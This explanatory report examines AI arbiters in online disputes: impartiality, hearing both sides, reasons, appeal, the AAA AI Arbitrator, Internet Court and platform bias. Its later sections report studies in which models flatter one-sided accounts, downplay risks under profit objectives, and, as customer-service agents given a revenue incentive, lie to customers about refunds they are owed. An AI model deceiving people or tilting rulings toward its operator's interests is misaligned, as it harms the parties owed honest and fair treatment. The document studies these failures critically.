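# AI Arbiters in Online Disputes: Impartiality, Hearing Both Sides, Reasons and Appeal

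## What an AI arbiter is and what it owes the parties

Online dispute resolution (ODR) settles disputes through a website or app instead of in a courtroom or hearing room. It grew alongside online trade, where a buyer and a seller may live in different countries and disagree over a sum too small to justify hiring a lawyer. An AI arbiter is an AI system that makes, drafts or recommends a ruling in such a dispute. The arbiter is often run by the platform, the company that runs the marketplace or service where the dispute arose.

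The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted Technical Notes on online dispute resolution (ODR) in 2016. They define ODR as a "mechanism for resolving disputes through the use of electronic communications" and similar technology. This deliberately broad definition covers ombudsmen and complaints boards as well as formal arbitration.

In an invented example, a seller lists a used camera on a marketplace for $400, described as "works perfectly, sold as seen". The buyer receives it and reports fungus in the lens, which can soften the picture. The marketplace has a guarantee that covers items "not as described", and the buyer wants a refund. Somebody has to decide whether the fungus was there when the seller sent the camera, whether a camera with fungus in it still works perfectly, and whether the rules allow "sold as seen" in a listing to limit the marketplace's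 own guarantee.

### Negotiation, mediation and adjudication

The buyer and seller might settle this by negotiation, for example by agreeing that the buyer keeps the camera and gets $150 back. In mediation, a third person helps them reach a deal but cannot impose one. In adjudication, the third person decides the dispute. Arbitration is the best-known private form of adjudication. UNCTAD's *E-Commerce and Development Report 2003* (2003) describes a neutral third party whose decision binds both sides.

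UNCITRAL arranged these as steps. The parties first negotiate through the platform. If that fails, the administrator of the scheme appoints a neutral, who tries to settle the dispute. If that fails too, the case may go to a "final stage". This is the stage where an arbiter would decide the case, but the Technical Notes, the best-known international text on ODR, leave its nature open. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* reports that the drafters wanted the process to end in arbitration but could not agree on whether the result should bind consumers who had accepted an arbitration clause before any dispute existed. European Union law restricts such clauses. The drafters tried two tracks, one ending in a binding award and the other in a recommendation, but after six years they still had no consensus.

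AI systems also mediate disputes, and a mediator may know things that an arbiter should not. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI mediators with novice human ones in a role-played dispute over a basketball jersey. Each disputant divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most, and the mediator could see both lists. Such lists help a mediator propose a trade, for example if the camera buyer cares mainly about money and the seller mainly about avoiding a bad review. An arbiter should not see them, because the seller's worry about a bad review has no bearing on whether the camera matched its listing. To address this problem, UNCITRAL's Technical Notes would let a party object to the neutral receiving information from the negotiation.

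### How an arbiter differs from a customer-service agent

Current arbiters run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and the models answer by continuing the text they receive. A company that builds a product on an LLM, called the operator, steers it mainly through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives first. For the camera dispute, the prompt might contain the terms of the guarantee, an instruction to read both parties' submissions, and a set form for the ruling. The claim, the reply and the evidence follow as more text.

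In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude should treat the operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should generally follow even odd-looking instructions from the operator if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. It acts on behalf of its "principals", who include the operator and the user but not other people in the conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

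It is roughly right to think of a marketplace as the employer of its customer-service chatbot. The marketplace may tell the chatbot to offer a voucher before it mentions a refund, much as it might tell a new employee. An arbiter, however, owes the buyer and the seller equal treatment, and it owes the marketplace no particular outcome. Yet an arbiter built on the same model has the same employer, and neither party writes its instructions. It can still be fair, since an employer can instruct an employee to be neutral, just as states pay judges to be impartial. But its neutrality depends on what the marketplace puts in the prompt and on whether anyone else can check it.

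Sycophancy can bias an arbiter, as its instructions can. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate a user excessively, even when the user is wrong. It comes partly from training, because developers tune models on human judgments of which of two answers is better, and people like to be agreed with. *PARROT* (2025) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on roughly 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%, a modest effect that training applies repeatedly.

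The test closest to an arbiter's job measures what researchers call moral sycophancy. Klem and Peters adapted it from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each post with a version told from the opposing side. A model failed a pair if it cleared the narrator in both versions. DeepSeek's model failed 43% of pairs through its consumer website and 82.3% through its API, the interface that software developers use. A platform building an arbiter would normally use the API. Each prompt contained only one side's story, so the figures do not show how the model would judge a dispute after reading both accounts. They are better read as a reason not to let a model form its view from the claim alone.

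Legal knowledge does not prevent this habit. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found models adopting the client's account as the premise of their analysis and then finding law to support it, which the paper calls "professionally packaged error". A lawyer who did this would have some excuse, because the client is paying for a sympathetic hearing, but an arbiter would have none if it started from the buyer's description of a ruined camera and then looked for a clause that fitted.

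### Three degrees of delegation

The term "AI arbiter" covers three arrangements that give the AI increasing authority. In the first, the AI recommends an outcome. A marketplace employee reads the camera file, sees a suggestion to refund, and decides. In the second, the AI writes a complete draft ruling, which has no effect until a person adopts it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works this way. In the third, the AI decides, and the $400 is transferred without anyone having read the file.

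The lines between these arrangements are not firm. If the person who signs the AI's drafts adopts every one after a few seconds, the AI is effectively deciding the cases. Disclosing only the formal arrangement therefore may not show the parties how much the AI decides. The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR), a standards body, wants providers to disclose the "role and magnitude of technology's influence" on the outcome. In UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), a group of experts proposed that platforms disclose the balance of control between human deciders and automated tools.

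Existing law and guidance mostly assume that a human makes the final decision. The Technical Notes describe a neutral as "an individual", and the French edition, UNCITRAL's *Notes techniques sur le règlement des litiges en ligne* (2017), makes clear that this means a natural person ("personne physique"). The 2026 expert submission to UNCITRAL doubts whether courts could enforce a purely automated "decision" under the New York Convention, the treaty through which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards. It cites UNCITRAL's guidance on automated contracting, which avoids the word "decision" on the ground that an automated system has no independent will and only generates the outcome of a process that a human deployed.

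This hardly matters in the camera dispute, because a marketplace that holds the buyer's payment can return it or release it to the seller without going to court. Full automation is legally weakest when someone needs a court to enforce the result, and a platform settling $400 disputes seldom does.

### The stages of a case

Whatever the degree of delegation, a complete case passes through the same stages.

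| Stage | In the camera dispute |
|---|---|
| Claim | The buyer asks for $400 back and gives the grounds |
| Notice | The platform tells the seller about the claim and passes on what the buyer sent |
| Reply | The seller answers, for instance that the buyer accepted the camera "as seen" |
| Evidence | Both send photographs and messages, and each sees what the other sent |
| Decision | The arbiter grants or refuses the refund |
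| Reasons | Both parties receive an explanation of the ruling |
| Review | A person checks the ruling, before it takes effect or afterwards |
| Appeal | The losing party asks another decider to change it |

UNCITRAL's Technical Notes cover the early stages in some detail. The claimant's notice should give the grounds of the claim and any solution the claimant proposes. The response should answer those grounds, and both should come with the evidence each party relies on. Deadlines run from when the administrator tells a party that a document is available, and the administrator can extend them. If the respondent doesn't reply, the case moves on after a reasonable time. The Technical Notes contain nothing on reasons or appeal, probably because the drafters had given up on defining the final stage.

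### Two old rules and their new versions

English law has long summed up fair procedure in two rules: nobody may judge their own case, and whoever decides a case must hear both sides. Both rules are much older than English law. A Roman imperial decree of AD 376 barred people from deciding their own cases.

Under the rule against judging one's own cause, an interest in the case is enough to disqualify a judge. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have sat in a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The rule about hearing the other side requires that a person know the case against them and have a fair chance to answer it before anyone decides it.

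Standards for online dispute resolution (ODR) restate the duties to be impartial and to hear both sides. In its Technical Notes, UNCITRAL recommends that a neutral declare their independence, disclose anything that might cast doubt on it, treat the parties equally and proceed on the basis of the communications before them. It also recommends that parties be able to object to the neutral's appointment. ICODR's nine principles include that ODR be "fair and impartial", "equal" and "transparent". They require providers to disclose conflicts of interest before service begins and to design their systems so that AI does not create or compound bias. ISO's *Transaction assurance in E-commerce*, a guidance standard for ODR services, has a nearly identical list of principles. The draft due-process standard in the 2026 submission to UNCITRAL borrows from the commission's model arbitration law and calls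 for equal treatment, a full opportunity to present one's case, and measures against "technological or algorithmic bias".

The safeguards are weaker in online dispute resolution, though. Lord Cottenham's interest disqualified him, but the Technical Notes call it only "desirable" for an ODR administrator to disclose ties to a particular vendor. The Technical Notes are not binding, and ICODR invites providers to certify their own compliance. The camera dispute would go to a grievance system run by the marketplace itself. The 2026 experts noted that such systems raise concerns about independence and impartiality, but advised UNCITRAL to leave them alone because consumer law differs too much between countries. The commission has since decided to continue its research on AI tools in arbitration, mediation and platform disputes, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL*.

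### The duties as tests

Principles this general are easy to endorse, but to find out whether an arbiter meets them, someone has to turn each one into a test that the arbiter could fail.

Impartiality becomes two checks. One concerns interest: who pays for the arbiter, who can change its instructions, and who loses money when a claim succeeds? If the camera refund would come out of the marketplace's own guarantee fund, the marketplace has a stake, however even-handed its prompt. The other is the swap test. Let R be the record, meaning everything the arbiter may base its ruling on, and let R′ be the same record with one irrelevant feature exchanged, such as the parties' names or whose account comes first. An impartial arbiter satisfies

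P(refund | R) = P(refund | R′).

The formula uses probabilities because an LLM can give different answers to identical input, so a tester has to run each version many times and compare the rates. The tester also has to choose which features to swap. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of judicial fairness in language models, separates substantive from procedural factors and cites evidence that judges may think less of claimants who appear without a lawyer. One useful swap would therefore be to rewrite the buyer's claim as a lawyer would, without changing the facts. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an arbiter that refused every refund would pass every swap.

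The platform's logs should make it possible to check whether both sides were heard. For each item that reached the arbiter, they should show when each party received it and how long that party had to respond. Every fact in the ruling should also trace back to an item that both sides saw. Suppose the platform gives the arbiter the buyer's history of refund requests without showing it to the buyer, and the arbiter refuses the claim partly because of it. The hearing has failed even if the refusal was correct, because the buyer had no chance to respond to that evidence.

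The duty to explain has less basis in tradition, since neither of the old rules requires reasons. ICODR comes nearest, with human oversight of the "path to outcome" when a provider uses AI. Reasons are adequate if the losing party could use them to find a mistake. The camera buyer could not do that with "Item as described, claim refused". Adequate reasons would state how the arbiter read "works perfectly", which photograph it relied on for the state of the lens, and why "sold as seen" did or did not limit the guarantee. The buyer could then reply that the photograph shows a different lens. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the ruling rather than justifying it afterwards. A tester can remove the photograph from the record and run the case again. If the stated reasons based the ruling on that photograph alone and the ruling does not change,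 the explanation was wrong.

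## Systems that decide disputes now

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit organisation founded in 1926 that runs private arbitrations. It launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the first version took only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. The AAA publishes the procedure, so outsiders can see each step a case goes through.

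In May 2026 a law firm's briefing, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), still described the American Arbitration Association's service as limited to construction disputes. The service's home page, *AI Arbitrator*, now offers it for commercial cases too, again only for two-party disputes decided on documents. The association expects to move into consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Those disputes often involve an individual with a single case against a company that arbitrates repeatedly.

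Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant starts a case by filing a short overview of the dispute, the sum or other remedy sought and the agreement to arbitrate. The claimant also pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent then has ten business days to accept the process and answer briefly. After that, the claimant submits its case, the respondent answers it, and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each step.

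The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions, which can contain written argument, exhibits and legal authorities. A document that a party filed at the outset counts only if the party includes it again in a submission. This restriction makes it easier to check later what the ruling could have relied on.

The AI then summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. Next, it writes an account of the whole case, including the parties' positions, the main issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this account, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

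The AI next summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each one, and takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis. It then drafts an award with citations to the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published before the launch. The arbitrator can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite any part of it. The parties do not see these steps and receive only the signed award.

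A party can therefore correct the AI's misunderstanding of its argument, but not faulty reasoning based on a correct understanding. If the camera dispute went through this process, the buyer could object to a summary that mentioned dust in the lens instead of fungus. But if the AI wrongly concluded that "sold as seen" cancelled the guarantee, the buyer would learn of it only from the final award. The parties then have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot revisit the decision itself.

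The AI also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. Dechert, another law firm, says the tool checks for conflicts of interest before the appointment. The arbitrator must disclose any interest in the outcome and any relationship with the parties or their representatives. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association replaces the arbitrator. The rules contain no similar procedure for objecting to the AI, but a party who distrusts it can decline the whole process at the start.

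### Who decides, and what the award is worth

In its rules, the association calls the AI's output a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. On its website, it describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, and says that a human always decides the outcome. The two descriptions are compatible, since the draft has no effect until the arbitrator signs it, but they suggest different jobs for the arbitrator, who could form a view and then consult the draft, or start with a complete draft and look for mistakes. The published workflow is closer to the second, though the arbitrator also comments on the AI's analysis before there is a draft.

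The number and kind of changes arbitrators make would help show how much they decide for themselves. The American Arbitration Association's presentation to UNCITRAL, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), lists human edits among the things the association reviews after launch, but gives no figures for them.

The signed award normally binds both sides, and a court can enter judgment on it. The parties can instead agree at the start that the award will be advisory. Neither may then cite it as evidence elsewhere, and no court can enter judgment on it unless both agree. This option could suit two companies that want a neutral opinion before negotiating.

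The human signature matters most if the winner has to enforce the award abroad. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's assessment of the tool, points out that the New York Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators". The loser might argue that an AI really made the award, or that enforcing it would violate that country's public policy. Akin Gump thinks a human arbitrator's review reduces the first risk but may not remove it.

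Both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If the respondent refuses but the contract already provides for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the association's ordinary process and the claimant gets the $2,500 back. A respondent that owes money and wants to delay paying therefore has little reason to choose the faster AI process, unless it expects to save on legal costs. Companies can avoid this problem by agreeing to the AI Arbitrator in their contract, before either knows which of them will be the claimant.

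Once a case is under way, it proceeds even if the respondent submits nothing. The American Arbitration Association closes it only if the claimant fails to submit its case and there is no counterclaim. The association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a January 2026 update that has the platform flag missing or incomplete submissions for the arbitrator. The update also lets a respondent who has filed a counterclaim reply in support of it, so that each side can have the last word on its own claim.

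### Training, testing and the claimed savings

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Akin Gump, they trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, which include the reasoning of the association's arbitrators, and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. This training gives the system relevant examples, but it can also lead the system to reproduce any bad habits the arbitrators had.

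Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association tested the AI on completed cases. Its benchmark was "human parity", meaning that the AI should do as well as human arbitrators but need not be perfect. This is sensible for a service that competes with them. But in its presentation the association did not report how many cases it used, how often the AI reached the same result, or how it scored cases where the AI disagreed with an award that might itself have been wrong. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the system met the standard comfortably or barely.

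The association has given different estimates of the time and money saved. On its website, it promises a resolution 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Akin Gump reports a projection of 30 to 45 days for a typical low-value, documents-only case, compared with 60 to 75 days in the ordinary process, and Bloomberg Government attributes the same figures to the association. According to Gowling WLG, the association estimates savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost.

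The first two figures are hard to reconcile. Going from 60 days to 30, or from 75 to 45, saves 50% or 40% of the time. A saving of 20–25% would leave an ordinary case taking roughly 45 to 60 days. The figures agree only if a slow case under the AI Arbitrator, at 45 days, is compared with a fast ordinary one, at 60. The association may have measured from different starting points or compared different kinds of case.

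Its own deadlines also make the lower projection look optimistic. The respondent's answer and the three submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The parties then comment on the summaries, and the award is due within five business days of the end of that stage. If everyone uses the full time, a case lasts more than nine weeks, even without extensions. Counting from the respondent's first answer still gives more than seven weeks. To finish in 30 to 45 days, the parties would have to file early. The AI can shorten the work between the last submission and the award, but most of the timetable is for the parties' own filings and comments.

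The American Arbitration Association's original estimate that its AI Arbitrator resolves disputes 20–25% faster cannot have come from cases the system had decided for real parties. Staff were already citing the figure in October 2025, before the launch, as a finding from "early testing". The association now attributes the same percentages to "early results" in construction disputes, but according to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026. The estimate may still turn out to be right.

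Quinn Emanuel attributes the absence of awards partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use the system, so it does not show that the system failed to work. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers interested in the tool but often reluctant to go first. That reluctance is understandable, because a lawyer who recommends the ordinary process and loses has less to explain to the client. The association's current page lists 17 arbitrators for the service and several industry prizes, but does not give the number of cases or awards. The association told UNCITRAL in February 2026 that the service was "a deployed and governed system", and it was deployed in the sense that people could use it.

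### A rehearsal for one side

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and gives the user a non-binding simulated decision. The association suggests using it to plan a legal strategy, prepare for settlement talks or align a client's expectations with the lawyer's. At launch the simulator covered documents-only construction disputes. In April, Dechert wrote that a simulator due in June would also cover commercial disputes.

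The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* warns users not to confuse the two products. Only the AI Arbitrator involves an opponent and an award issued by a human. This difference limits how much a user can infer from a favourable simulation. A contractor who uploads its own invoices and account of a delay may get a confident prediction of success only because the simulation lacks the owner's photographs of the defective work. The tests of moral sycophancy described earlier are a further reason for caution about one-sided accounts.

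The simulator could also give an advantage to a party that uses it before a real case. Dechert recommends it for trial runs of a party's submissions, and advises clients to write for "AI readability", with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and short position statements. Most of this is also good advice for writing to a human arbitrator, but a party can't try ten versions of an argument on a human arbitrator before the hearing and keep the one that works best. A company with many similar disputes has more reason to learn how the system responds, and can spread the cost over all of them. The advantage would be smaller if both parties had access to the simulator and the human arbitrator read the original documents as well as the AI's summaries.

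### Marketplace claims

The camera buyer would probably not use the AAA, because the filing fee is more than six times the price of the camera and the seller would have to agree. The buyer would instead claim under the marketplace's guarantee.

Automated rulings on such claims are older than current LLMs, and reports of them at eBay go back at least to 2015. Many claims do not require software that can weigh an argument, because a system can decide them by applying fixed rules. It can order a refund if a buyer reports that a parcel never arrived and the carrier has no record of delivering it, or close a claim if the buyer misses the deadline for returning the item.

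The claim about fungus in the lens is harder because it calls for judgment about photographs and wording. In its presentation to UNCITRAL, the AAA divided its own work similarly, assigning interpretation, reasoning and drafting to LLMs and steps with a fixed answer to ordinary rule-based software. A marketplace that describes a decision as automated could mean either kind of system. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time its conditions are met, which makes the mistake easy to reproduce, while an LLM may decide two nearly identical claims differently.

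eBay, Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal and Alibaba all handle disputes between their users. A user typically accepts the process along with the other terms of the service, long before any dispute. For the camera buyer, the important parts of those terms are the grounds for a refund, the deadlines and the evidence to send. None of these reveals whether software or an employee will decide the claim. To learn that, the buyer would need a separate statement of which claims the platform automates, whether a person reads the file before the money moves, and how the buyer can ask for one.

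A marketplace can enforce its rulings through the payments it holds, so it needs the parties' cooperation less than the AAA does. The AAA's AI Arbitrator requires the parties' consent, which protects them but also helps to keep cases away from it. A marketplace can automate its rulings without asking its users for consent again, so they depend more on what it chooses to disclose.

### Arbitrus.ai

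Arbitrus.ai offers private arbitration in which an AI makes the decision instead of a human arbitrator. This is the fullest of the three degrees of delegation. Unlike a marketplace, a private arbitrator does not ordinarily hold the money in dispute, so if the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the decision.

In the United States the court would apply the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. One argument for enforcing an award by AI is that the parties agreed to a machine and should get what they agreed to. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. Congress was not thinking of robot arbitrators in 1925, as she points out, and the Act does not clearly define arbitration.

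Whether courts treat an AI's ruling as an ordinary arbitration award matters a great deal because awards are hard to appeal. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. They generally cannot examine the reasoning, and Horton doubts that even an invented legal citation would be enough on its own. If an AI's ruling counts as an award, the loser could be stuck with a badly reasoned decision. If it does not, the winner may have paid for a decision that is hard to enforce against an unwilling opponent.

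States could also regulate the use of AI in arbitration. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the federal Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. A state might have more success with a narrower rule against full automation, or with conditions on fairness and transparency.

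It is unconfirmed whether Arbitrus.ai has decided a real dispute between opposing parties. A company can sell such a service, and customers can write it into their contracts, long before any dispute arises. A ruling that the loser challenged in court would be more informative than sales or contract clauses.

### Internet Court

Software agents can now buy and sell on behalf of people and companies, and disputes can arise over whether one side delivered. The GenLayer Foundation and its partners launched Internet Court in July 2026 to handle these disputes. Validators, the computers that approve transactions on a network, decide the cases by running different AI models and voting on the outcome. A contested result goes to a larger panel.

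Suppose the camera buyer sent an agent to find a camera that "works perfectly", and the seller's agent accepted the order. A single model deciding the dispute might interpret the phrase too generously because of a quirk in its training. Using several models makes the ruling less dependent on any one of them and gives a company that supplies one model less influence over the result.

The case for larger panels rests on an old piece of arithmetic, known as Condorcet's jury theorem after the eighteenth-century mathematician. Let each of n validators, with n odd, reach the right answer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

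P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of validators that vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is 0.8, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2%, and a panel of eleven 98.8%. These panel sizes are examples, not the ones Internet Court uses.

The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for contested cases. One is that p is above one half. If each model has only a 40% chance of deciding a certain kind of case correctly, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of eleven only 25%. Parties are more likely to contest rulings in difficult cases than in easy ones, so a larger panel will often decide the cases in which the models are weakest.

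The other assumption is that validators make errors independently. Different models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them by similar methods, so they can share a mistake. If every available model misreads the contract in the same way in one case out of ten, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time, however many validators join it. Escalation is good at correcting a small panel whose members happened to be unrepresentative. To correct a shared error, the court would need new evidence or a decider that doesn't make the same mistake.

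A company can support a court for agents before its own agents have anything to dispute, so support from partners does not show that agents are using the court. Evidence of use would be cases between unrelated parties, with money at stake and rulings that took effect. The proportion of rulings changed by a larger panel would be especially useful, though a low figure could mean either that the first panels were accurate or that the models had repeated the same errors.

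### The systems compared

| System | Who may use it | What the AI does | Who decides | What gives the ruling force | Evidence of use and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Two parties who both agree, in documents-only construction or commercial cases | Summarises both sides' submissions, analyses the issues and drafts an award | A human arbitrator, who can rewrite the draft | A signed award that courts can enforce, unless the parties chose an advisory one | No award as of March 2026; savings first claimed from testing |
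| Resolution Simulator | One party, without the opponent | Predicts a decision from that party's submissions | Nobody; the result is a simulation | Nothing; it is for planning | Launched in March 2026; use unconfirmed |
| Marketplace claims | Buyers and sellers on the platform | Decides some claims at eBay, according to reports since 2015 | The platform, through software or staff | The platform's control of the payment | Current extent of automation unclear |
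| Arbitrus.ai | Parties who agree to arbitration by AI | Decides the dispute | The AI | The parties' contract; enforcement in court is doubtful | Rulings in real disputes unconfirmed |
| Internet Court | AI agents that trade with each other | Several models vote | A panel of validators, then a larger one if the result is contested | The arrangements the agents accepted | Partners' backing announced; use unconfirmed |

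## Bias toward the platform that runs the arbiter

Platform bias is a tilt in rulings toward whatever serves the company that runs or pays for the arbiter. It can arise in four ways, none of which requires anyone to ask for a biased ruling. The platform can write a system prompt that favours itself. It can train the arbiter, or choose between versions of it, based on how much money it saves or how many customers it keeps. It can train the arbiter on past rulings that already leaned one way. Or it can write rules that favour itself, which the arbiter then applies correctly.

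### Who gains from refusing the refund

A marketplace earns commission from sellers, so one might expect its arbiter to side with them. In the camera dispute, the direction depends on who pays the $400 and whose business the marketplace would miss more. Let c be the share of the refund that the marketplace pays itself. Let S be the future business it would lose from the seller by granting the refund, B the future business it would lose from the buyer by refusing, and F any fee it charges the seller when a claim succeeds. Its gain from refusing is

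G = 400c + S − B − F.

The figures below are invented, but the signs matter more than the amounts.

| Arrangement | c | S | B | F | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace pays from its own guarantee | 1 | $40 | $60 | $0 | $380 |
| The seller pays, plus a fee | 0 | $40 | $60 | $20 | −$40 |
| The seller pays, plus a fee, but is a large shop | 0 | $500 | $60 | $20 | $420 |

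An arbiter that served the marketplace's finances would refuse the buyer in the first and third cases and grant the refund in the second, on the same photographs. The large shop benefits from being a repeat player, a party that appears in many disputes and can therefore influence who decides them and how. A high refund rate is no proof of independence either, since a marketplace that charges sellers may be buying its customers' loyalty with the sellers' money. (Models may also lean toward buyers for reasons unconnected with the platform, which is a separate question of accuracy.)

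### What the operator may tell the arbiter

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer (OpenAI's term for the operator), then those of the user. Quoted text and attached documents have no authority by default, so the model should treat them as information and ignore any commands in them. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what the developer has told the model and that their goals "may not align with the developer's goals".

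In the camera dispute, the marketplace is the developer, so its instructions outrank anything the buyer or seller writes. This is partly appropriate, because an arbiter that obeyed a party would be useless. But the ranking could also accidentally lead to unequal treatment. If the buyer chats with the arbiter while the platform pastes in the seller's reply as a document, the buyer's requests have a user's authority and the seller's have none. A careful platform would submit both sides' accounts in the same form.

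OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. It encourages other developers to follow its principles on transparency and customisation but does not require them to, as long as they comply with its usage policies. It relies partly on competition, expecting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. Competition is a weak restraint on a marketplace's arbiter, because buyers choose a site for what it sells and are unlikely to have compared arbiters first. Anthropic's constitution gives operators similarly wide latitude.

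Even an ordinary business objective can affect a model's judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models reviewed documents for a fictional consumer-goods manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous sign of a safety or compliance problem and a reassurance from an in-house expert. In one, workplace incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, while the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the reporting threshold. In some trials, the prompt made profitability the model's "primary objective". It also included warnings against both needless escalation and missing serious risks, and did not include any instruction to play a risk down.

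In the 3,600-trial experiment, the paragraph setting a profit objective raised the share of judgments that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models almost always acknowledged the risk, but with the profit objective they more often gave financial reasons for dismissing it. Three models barely changed, while two shifted by more than 15 points.

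A follow-up experiment removed the warning about needless escalation and compared different objectives in four of the models. Instructions to pursue profit still raised acceptance of the reassurance by 8.3 points, and instructions to use "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety had almost no effect. A marketplace therefore cannot make its prompt neutral just by deleting the word "profit".

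Nobody argued the other side in these internal reviews, so the size of the effect may not carry over to disputes. But as with the camera claim, a reasonable reviewer could decide either way on these documents. That is why So chose them, since every model escalated unambiguous violations whatever its objective. A marketplace arbiter might likewise handle missing parcels correctly and be biased only on claims like fungus in a lens, in which case testing it on easy cases would not reveal the problem.

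### Refunds the company would rather not pay

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested how 18 models, acting as customer-service agents, respond when a customer has a clear right to something the company would rather not provide. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases across eight areas, including retail refunds, rental deposits, health insurance and debt collection. In 64 cases a written rule entitles the customer to a remedy, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse.

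Before each conversation, the model read the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question about whether the customer qualified for the remedy. It then talked to a simulated customer for up to ten turns and had to finish with one of two actions, such as refunding the customer's card or issuing store credit. The researchers counted lies only when the customer was entitled to the remedy and the model had recognised this. This ruled out ignorance of the entitlement as an explanation, but not every mistake about fees or deadlines.

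Each case ran under three sets of instructions. In the control, a note told the agent to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. In the incentive condition for refunds, a private note told the agent that a cash refund would count against its performance and that it should avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note did not mention lying, but it was blunt, and most platforms would probably write something milder. In the third condition, the instructions told the agent to deny the entitlement and invent a reason.

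Under the incentive, models made false statements in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average. In the control, no model with a reported figure exceeded 2.1%. Rates under the incentive differed greatly between models, as this selection shows. The ranges cover customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the agent.

| Model | False statements under the incentive | When told to deceive |
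|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–1.6% | 0–1.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 12.5–24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9–37.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9–39.1% | 84.4–87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2–54.0% | 85.9–87.3% |

A platform's choice of model can therefore matter as much as its prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely lied under the incentive but lied in more than a third of conversations when told to.

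For the 15 models with complete logs, 67.2% of the lies under the incentive came in conversations where the agent never told the customer about the option they were entitled to. In the rest, the agent mentioned the option but also said something false, for instance about a fee. If only lies in conversations without disclosure are counted, the lie rate falls from 21.9% to 14.7%.

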